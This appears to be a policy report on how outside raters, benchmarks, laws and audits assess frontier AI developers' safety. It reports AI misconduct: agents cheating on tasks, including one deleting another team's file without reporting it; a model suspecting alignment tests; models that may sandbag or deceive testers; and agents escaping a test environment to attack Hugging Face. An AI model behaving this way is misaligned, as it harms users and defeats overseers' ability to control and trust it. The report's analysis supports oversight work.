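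The criteria cover four stages. A company should identify its risks, decide how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reduce the risk to that level, and make somebody responsible for all this. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard, and weighted the criteria by importance. One researcher scored the first three stages and another scored the fourth. Two more then checked the results.

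Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere 8 percent. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would score only 52 percent. None of the twelve companies gave a number for the maximum risk it was willing to impose on society. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Few of these companies had frameworks before 2024, while aviation has had decades to learn from its accidents.

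Stelling and colleagues ignored everything outside the frameworks, including research papers and reports on particular models. This stops large companies from gaining an advantage by publishing more, but it also gives a company credit for a promise whether or not the company keeps it. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The researchers worry that their ratings could encourage companies to write better promises without changing anything else.

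The study also leaves out companies that have no framework to grade, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. Cohere, which finished last of the twelve, had published one. SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third.

### Why company documents are hard to compare

Developers usually publish test results without the details needed to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts. Only IBM released them for tests of risk. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but none gave enough detail for an outsider to check it.

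The missing details can change a result completely. Suppose two developers test the same model on dangerous biology tasks, and it has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each time it tries one. The first developer gives it one try at each task and reports a success rate of 10 percent. The second gives it ten tries and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the tries are independent, it will report

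1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

If both developers treat 50 percent as the danger level, only the second has to add safeguards. A reader who saw just the two percentages would think the second developer had a much more dangerous model.

Besides choosing the number of tries, testers can give a model better instructions, more time or extra software. These efforts to bring out its full ability are called elicitation. A low score for a dangerous ability is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to find it, which is why the Future of Life Institute has a separate indicator for elicitation.

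A model may also do well on a test because the questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. So if two models both score 80 percent, one may be able to solve new problems while the other was already trained on most of the problems in the test.

Readers also can't always find out whether anyone else checked the work. Five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, named the outside bodies they hired to assess risk, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. If a developer writes "external experts tested the model" without naming them, the testing could have been a month's work by a specialist laboratory or an afternoon's work by two consultants.

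### Giving every model the same test

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids many of these problems because one organisation gives the same tests to models from many developers. The company publishes results from 17 benchmarks of its own and a report on each of 78 models. It keeps the test questions private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from judging their quality.

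*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

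| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

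Each percentage is an average over the 25 scenarios, so models with different patterns of cheating can get the same score. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others will score 4 percent, and so will a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A user could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for one kind of task, but that wouldn't work with the second model because it cheats occasionally in every scenario.

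Other benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Gemini 4 Neon, but attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 95 percent chance with Neon. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban a user who keeps trying, but both models look much less secure against repeated attempts than against a single one.

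Gray Swan tests models after their developers release them. Its results can't show whether a developer tested a model properly before release, how it uses unreleased models internally, or who inside the company could stop a launch. The document-based raters try to assess these things.

Unlike the non-profits and universities, the start-up Gray Swan has to find paying customers, and developers who want to improve their models' safety are obvious candidates. It publishes an independence policy, which matters more for a business than for a university. Its change log for 2 December lists a new credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark and results for a version of an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". So Meta seems to have contributed to one of the tests, and Gray Swan seems to be testing a product of its own.

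### How far three rankings agree

In December 2025, five companies had ratings from the Future of Life Institute, the Transparency Index and SaferAI. Putting the five in order on each gives these ranks:

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Wan and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 |
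| Meta | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A simple way to compare two rankings is to take every possible pair of companies and check whether both raters put the same one first. Five companies make ten pairs. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement, is

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) ÷ all pairs.

Kendall's τ equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and it averages 0 for random ones. Any two of the three raters agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, so τ is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

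This is moderately good agreement, but with only five companies it could be due to chance. Two random rankings would agree on at least eight of the ten pairs 12 percent of the time. The agreement among all three raters is more convincing, because they agree on seven pairs and three random rankings would agree on only two or three on average.

Four of those seven pairs involve Anthropic. Without it, six pairs remain, and any two raters agree on four of them, so τ falls to 0.33. Two random rankings would agree at least that well 38 percent of the time. All three raters still put OpenAI above both Meta and xAI, and Google above xAI. For the other three pairs, a customer choosing between the two companies would get a different answer depending on which rating they used.

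### Different subjects or different judgements?

The three raters disagree about three pairs of companies, and the reasons are not the same.

Wan and colleagues rank Google above OpenAI, while the other two raters rank OpenAI above Google. The difference comes from what they chose to measure. Google disclosed more than OpenAI about how it acquired training data, how it gives outsiders access to its model and how it releases the model, none of which counts for much in a safety rating. Of the 100 transparency indicators, 17 concern risks, safeguards and monitoring after release. On those 17, OpenAI scored 12, Anthropic 11, Google 6, Meta 3 and xAI 0. All three raters therefore put OpenAI ahead of Google when only these 17 transparency indicators are counted.

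The same calculation puts OpenAI one point ahead of Anthropic. Wang and colleagues also ranked OpenAI first in their study of the White House commitments. Anthropic's first place is therefore less secure than it looks, even though it is the only result on which the three December ratings agree completely.

Only the Future of Life Institute's panel ranked xAI above Meta, and the two were nearly tied, since both had a D. By July 2026, the panel had reversed the order, and it now matches the other two raters.

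The best example of raters disagreeing is their assessment of Meta's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's 22 percent and Google DeepMind's 20 percent. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel ranked them in the opposite order, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, even though it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

The detailed scores help to explain this. Meta scored 41 percent to Google DeepMind's 13 for explaining how its models could lead to a catastrophe, and 22 percent to 4 for stating how much risk it would accept. Google DeepMind scored higher for covering known types of risk, with 43 percent to Meta's 18. Identifying risks and deciding what is acceptable make up half of SaferAI's total, and Meta led on that half. The totals imply that Google DeepMind led slightly on the other half. Google DeepMind would overtake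 Meta if the first half counted for less than about 28 percent of the total, and the panel's reviewers were free to weight it that way. But both companies also updated their frameworks before the panel graded them, so the raters may have differed partly because the documents had changed.

ESG agencies also disagree about the same company, but they can draw on figures that auditors have checked. The AI raters often depend on the same unaudited documents. The Future of Life Institute borrows from SaferAI, and Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study. If a developer exaggerated how well it had tested a model, all of these raters might believe the claim, and their agreement would then not be evidence that it was true.

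Gray Swan's results are a more independent check because they come from the models' behaviour. Four of the developers in the cheating table also have a grade from July 2026. If Gemini 4 Neon represents Google DeepMind, the order by cheating is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. This matches the panel's order on five of six pairs, and the exception is again OpenAI and Anthropic.

If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google DeepMind instead, the company falls below xAI and the number of pairs that agree drops to four. Google DeepMind's models range from 8 to 63 percent, a wider gap than that between OpenAI's Astra and xAI's Grok. A business deciding which model to trust with its files would learn more from that model's result than from any grade given to its developer.

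## Have frontier AI developers changed in response to outside scrutiny?

A poor grade or a failed test makes AI safer only if somebody acts on it, and the developer is usually best placed to do so. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined how often developers had visibly acted on such results. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and searched for responses from companies and policymakers.

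### Serious findings and public replies

The researchers sorted what they collected in four steps.

1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They classed 211 of these as trackable. Such a finding was adverse, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
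4. For 25 of the 179, the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. For the other 154, or 86 percent, it had not.

A company was counted as responding only if it described a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Whether a remedy is "proportionate" is a matter of judgement, so another team might put a few findings in the other group. But defining hazards by the developers' own frameworks makes it harder for companies to dismiss the findings as trivial.

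Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 trackable findings, or 19 percent, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent may include findings that companies acted on. A developer may fix a weakness quietly, because a detailed account could help attackers or a plaintiff's lawyer, or it may announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent, even within a single company. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms.

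Let *m* be the share of significant findings that led to a proportionate fix, and *v* the chance that the developer published a fix and credited the finding. The researchers could observe only the product:

*m* × *v* = 14 percent.

If developers fixed half of the problems, *v*, the share of fixes with a public response, must have been 28 percent, and they quietly fixed about 42 percent of the 154 findings that have no public response. If they fixed only a fifth, *v* must have been 70 percent, and they quietly fixed about 7 percent of the 154. The count fits both cases equally well. Developers also had less than four months to respond to the August 2026 findings before the study came out.

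The 14 percent could also overstate outsiders' influence. A company may thank an evaluator for a fix it was already planning because its own testers had found the same flaw. In Belnap's tax experiment, 17 percent of the companies that nobody named published a statement anyway, but Casper's team had no control group, so they could not estimate the equivalent figure for AI. They conclude only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited.

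Even a public reply can be impossible to check. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that external testing it had organised confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious attempt to bypass them for hacking. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was unable to verify the final version.

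Evaluators could learn more by repeating each failed test on the developer's next model, whether or not anyone had announced a fix. New models often improve for unrelated reasons, so evaluators would also need a comparison group of equally serious weaknesses they had found but not yet reported.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. Wan and colleagues report the results of its three editions so far, which should make it possible to see whether companies became more open after the first scores appeared.

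| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Who gathered the evidence | Researchers | Companies | Seven companies; researchers for the other six |

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers relied on information that was already public. No company scored above 54, but 82 of the indicators were each met by at least one company. Most of what any one company did not disclose was therefore the kind of information that another company had published.

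In the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to write reports about themselves, which could include information they had never released. Companies published something new on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that had also been in the first edition contributed. The new information mostly concerned three subjects:

- **Labour.** Several companies clarified that they did not use human workers to create training data.
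- **Computing power.** Several revealed for the first time how many computing operations and what hardware they had used to train their main model.
- **Rules for users.** Several explained how their usage policies worked and how they enforced them.

This is the best evidence that a rater changed what AI developers do. Only seven months had passed, and the new information appeared in reports that the companies wrote at the researchers' request. If each new disclosure earned a point, the average score without those disclosures would have been about 41, only four points higher than in 2023.

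But the disclosures varied in value. Outsiders can learn something about a model's scale from figures for computing power, whereas a company that employs nobody to write training data loses nothing by admitting it. These were also all changes in what companies published, and a company can describe its usage policy in full without enforcing it any better.

The fall to 41 in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers made several changes at once. They revised the indicators, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time and compiled the evidence for six companies themselves.

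The new companies can't account for the whole fall, because most companies scored in both years also lost points. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral reported on itself in 2024 but not in 2025, so some of its fall may reflect the missing report. Meta and OpenAI reported on themselves both times, which leaves two main explanations: they became more secretive, or the revised indicators covered information they had never disclosed. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how much of the fall was a real decline in disclosure.

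Some companies became less open on the same subject. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Its overall score still rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Meta's and OpenAI's scores fell, taking them from the top two places among the six companies that appeared in all three editions to the bottom two by 2025.

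Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. If so, embarrassment can get a large developer to catch up with its peers but won't improve the group as a whole.

### Four developers weaken their pledges to pause

Many safety researchers care most about whether a developer would stop if its models became too dangerous. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger limits. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors were doing. The institute urged Anthropic, for example, to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.

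Outside criticism does little to hold a developer to a promise that has become very expensive to keep. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer $2 billion in business lost to rivals, while breaking its promise to pause would cost $300 million in lawsuits and lost goodwill. The developer would break the promise. Weakening it a year earlier would be cheaper still, since that might cost only $20 million in bad publicity. Critics would have to make weakening the promise cost more than the developer expects to lose by keeping it.

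SB 53 could add to the temptation to weaken commitments, because it penalizes developers for failing to follow their own frameworks but not for promising less in them. The law's fines are too small to be the main reason for the retreat, however. Competition is a better explanation, since some of the companies cited it themselves.

The rankings did little to discourage the four companies from retreating. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed in first, second and third place. Anyone who looked only at the order, as patients seem to have done with hospital rankings, would not have known that the leaders had all retreated.

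In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, described its company survey as "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies had answered it, compared with little or no interest at first. He may be right about the discussions, but he has an obvious interest in thinking so, and answering a survey is much easier than honouring a pledge to pause. Mistral came last and disputed the index's method, which was also easier than changing its practices. It told Axios that the index penalises companies whose model weights anyone can download, because their business customers can add their own safety controls.

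### The first public test of SB 53

A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 little more than a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which ranks the dangers its models pose.

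The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. If the framework required them for this model, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore the law.

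OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply. Its safety report on the model stated that developers needed the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The two sides were therefore applying different rules:

- **Midas Project:** high cybersecurity risk is enough to require the safeguards.
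- **OpenAI:** the safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and found no ambiguity.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded that the model lacked this ability based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

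OpenAI's defence is weakest on timing. A developer can amend its framework, so OpenAI could have clarified the wording before it released the model. Instead, it explained the rule in the same document that declared the model had passed. Still, a breach would be difficult to prove. An enforcer would have to show that the Midas Project's reading was correct, or that the experts were wrong about an ability nobody can measure directly. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

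The watchdog's second, simpler complaint concerned a separate Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53. It committed the company to giving every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three breaches.

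OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and described the new document as explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project notes that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so at least one of the four ratings had no obvious substitute.

Anyone can check the September complaint by opening three reports and looking for four ratings, whereas the February complaint depended on how a phrase was interpreted and on an expert judgement. A small watchdog can therefore enforce a framework much more easily if it commits the developer to publish a specific result than if it commits the developer to act when its own experts see a danger.

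### What the attorney general did next

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, appears to have taken no public action on the February complaint, but he has opened a formal investigation into a separate incident. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta announced the investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

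The state sued in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

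Raters who rely on public documents could not have found that last figure, and even the state had trouble getting details. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested any of these allegations.

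The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because unfair-competition law can cover breaches of other statutes. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. The Midas Project, a watchdog, had made a similar accusation and may have influenced how the state framed its case, but the state's published account begins with the attack.

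The Midas Project had already raised *p* in the expected-cost expression, the chance that somebody notices, to almost one for the breaches it alleged. Until the attack, there was little sign that *q*, the chance that an audience acts, had also risen. The volunteers who complained about Chinese polluters had clearer violations to point to and a regulator that feared unrest. The lawsuit could also make *L*, the loss to the firm, much larger than an SB 53 fine, since the state is asking for an injunction as well as penalties.

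### Raters, law, customers or competition?

The safety frameworks are the strongest evidence of the law's influence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It was still urging the other four companies it grades, three in China and one in France, to publish a full framework. The institute grades all nine, so scrutiny alone can't explain the difference.

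The comparison is rough because the American companies are also generally larger and attract more attention from English-speaking journalists, and because Mistral is subject to European law but has no full framework. Several American companies had frameworks before SB 53 existed, so the law probably explains why the frameworks became more detailed better than why they exist. The institute also found that the fuller versions sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

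Raters may deserve some of the credit for disclosures that the law requires. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the first Transparency Index for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. If those requirements make companies disclose more, the index will have contributed, even if no developer worried about its score.

Customers seem to matter for openness. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78 points, while the other ten companies averaged about 30. A bank that buys an AI model has lawyers and technical staff who can demand documents before signing a contract, which few users of a free chatbot would do. Smaller developers may also use openness to distinguish themselves from famous rivals, so a survey of what business buyers ask for would be useful.

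Competition works against pledges to pause, but it may favour rules that bind every company at once. By September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and were under way before that month's alarm about AI safety. A developer that submits to the same test as its rivals has less reason to fear losing customers by being cautious.

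The attack on Hugging Face seems to have changed OpenAI's public position more than any rating did. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators by the end of September. OpenAI's request doesn't show that it tests its models more safely, and the company may simply have expected tougher rules and wanted to help write them.

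There are too few frontier developers to run an experiment like Belnap's that names some companies and leaves others alone. A rater could instead randomise within each company. It could list 20 missing disclosures for each of nine developers, send each developer its full list privately, and then publicise ten items chosen at random from each list. New laws, customers and rivals would affect both halves of a list equally, so if developers disclosed more of the publicised items, publicity would be the reason. A developer embarrassed about one item might also disclose the unpublicised ones, and the experiment would then understate the effect of publicity.

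## Access, independence and audience: what AI raters would need

Publicity works only if somebody outside the company knows the facts. Raters could learn about incidents such as the losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI if developers gave them access. But a rater that needs a developer's permission to do its work has a new reason to soften its criticism, and somebody still has to act on what it finds.

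### Why public documents are not enough

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors argue that nobody can judge a frontier developer with confidence from public information alone. They propose frontier AI audits, in which an outside body uses non-public information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security.

Readers of a developer's test results usually can't tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results, and Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become even less useful. A developer may use its most dangerous models only internally, where no outsider can test them. It may also publish less to keep information from criminals and hostile states, and developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make weapons. As systems combine several models, testers can learn less from the final answer about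 how the system produced it. More capable models may also deceive testers or deliberately do badly on tests.

An accurate test of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company as a whole. An auditor might examine the main product and miss an internal research tool with wider permissions, or the developer might loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still help when other software sends it the same task in small steps. Good safeguards on the public product offer little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights and run the model without those safeguards.

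Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of its models, two of which have weak safeguards. An auditor who tests only the main product, which has strong ones, will find nothing wrong. An auditor who picks five versions at random will miss both weak ones only if they are among the 15 left out, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 45 percent.

Testing ten versions raises the chance to 76 percent. If the developer picks the versions, it could be zero.

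Some of the best evidence that raters need deeper access comes from a developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo had also read records of its reasoning, and in 52 percent of these runs it found clear signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. It found none in the comparison runs. Someone who saw only the scores would have trusted the result more than the evidence justified.

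### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can rule out, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels and give what they call loose estimates of the costs.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What could still escape notice | Rough cost | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months testing one system from outside, with a little internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
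| 2. Moderate | Months of deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, interviews with staff | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Years of full access to every model, with authority to examine anything | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
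| 4. Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors had already tried the first level when the proposal came out. The second level depended on agreed methods and better protection for trade secrets. The dates for the top two levels were based on large investments beginning soon. The proposal recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers.

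The level matters because a pass means little if careless companies also pass. Suppose four out of five developers are careful, and an auditor passes 95 percent of the careful ones. At the first level it also passes 40 percent of the careless ones, because it takes most of what they say on trust. A pass then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 80 percent to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 90 percent.

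If deeper access cut the share of careless developers that pass to 5 percent, a pass would raise the chance that a developer is careful to 99 percent. A customer who hears only that a developer "passed an independent audit" can't tell how much access the auditor had.

A second-level audit would cost at least as much as the largest fine New York can impose for a first violation, so a developer that worried only about the fine would have little reason to buy one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate the safety of frontier AI full time, and they think the field could probably audit every frontier developer at the lower levels but not at the highest. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out or use these audits, including Apollo and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, so they would benefit if demand for audits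 grew.

### What developers are willing to show

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors are useful for confirming a developer's own tests, trying different methods and supplying rare expertise, for example on classified subjects. But it regards outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a substitute, because internal teams know the systems best and few outside organisations are qualified. In its account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results.

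There are some good reasons for confidentiality. Repeating a test exactly may require a nearly identical model, every prompt and scoring rule, and equipment that the developer cannot share securely. If a developer publishes its test questions, later models may learn the answers in training. Details of a failed safeguard can help attackers. An auditor that works for several rivals could carry secrets from one to another. Privacy and export laws also limit what some auditors may see.

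Brundage and colleagues accept most of this, and it is part of their case for audits. They argue that if the public can't safely see the evidence, somebody trustworthy should see it on its behalf. They suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a separate team examines a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions that might exploit them. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

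The main disagreement is over who decides what the auditor sees. Frontier Model Forum members describe an arrangement in which the developer decides. At the third assurance level, by contrast, the auditor could examine any area of concern. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. It would be hard to call an audit independent if the company could refuse access to anything it liked.

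OpenAI has gone further than the Forum in describing what a good evaluation report should contain. It wants evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how they checked for cheating. For example, when the AI Security Institute raised the computing budget in a hacking test tenfold, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was only a minimum for what the model could do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after excluding successes that came from exploiting shortcuts.

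These are useful standards, and OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning records since GPT-5. But OpenAI makes the recommended detail subject to security and confidentiality concerns. It also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own software for AI agents. That makes the test more realistic, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how it is evaluated.

### Whom the evaluators know

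In September 2026 an argument broke out over whether the evaluators were independent enough. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left for METR.

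Critics also objected to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangers from advanced AI. An evaluator that already believes AI is very dangerous might be too harsh, whereas the other complaint, about friends at the companies, suggests it might be too lenient.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models. The criticism Curi describes concerns METR's relationships, not mistakes in its findings. To test fairly for bias, evaluators with and without such ties could examine the same model without seeing each other's results.

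METR's answer deals with money but not access. Developers currently take part in most evaluations voluntarily and negotiate the terms in private. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may avoid findings that could make it lose access to the next model. In the earlier inequality for gatekeepers, *F* < *e*(*R* + *D*), *F* was what an auditor gained by being lenient. For an evaluator that accepts no fee, *F* is the value of being invited back. That could be worth more than a fee to a small organisation that exists only to test frontier models.

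The usual remedies include disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts and making people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor. But in a field of a few hundred people, waiting periods would exclude some of those who best understand the models. A legal right of access would help more, because evaluators would have less reason to soften their findings if developers could not shut them out.

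### Who should pay?

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most AI evaluation today. Credit rating agencies gave more generous ratings to borrowers who paid for them, and auditors could be similarly generous to AI companies that hire them. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the third level. They list several possible arrangements but recommend none, because there is little evidence about which works best.

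- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk.
- A regulator could pay auditors from a common fund.
- Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay, as clients of the defence contractor Booz Allen already do when it evaluates AI systems for them.
- An industry body could collect a levy from every developer.

A levy need not be large. If developers had combined sales of $50 billion a year, a charge of 0.1 percent would raise $50 million, enough for ten audits at $5 million each. The levy would also remove the advantage a company gains by refusing to pay for an audit when its rivals do.

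A developer that picks its own auditor could look for the most lenient organisation on the list even if a public fund paid the bill, just as borrowers shop for ratings. Removing the developer's choice of auditor is probably more important than removing its role in paying. Evaluators funded by philanthropy are also open to outside influence, because donors have views of their own.

### Who could act on a bad verdict?

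State attorneys general have the most obvious power. California's has already sued OpenAI, and New York announced an enforcement unit in November 2026, before its RAISE Act takes effect in January. But an attorney general needs evidence that a developer broke the law, and a finding that a model is riskier than it should be does not show that. A more useful finding would be that a developer released a model without following its own safety framework, which both states' laws penalise. A second-level auditor could establish this by reading the company's records and interviewing the people who approved the release.

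Insurers can act without proving that anyone broke the law. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim. The insurer must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If a $1 million audit leads the insurer to lower its estimate to 1 percent, the break-even premium falls by $10 million, so the developer has a good reason to pass the audit.

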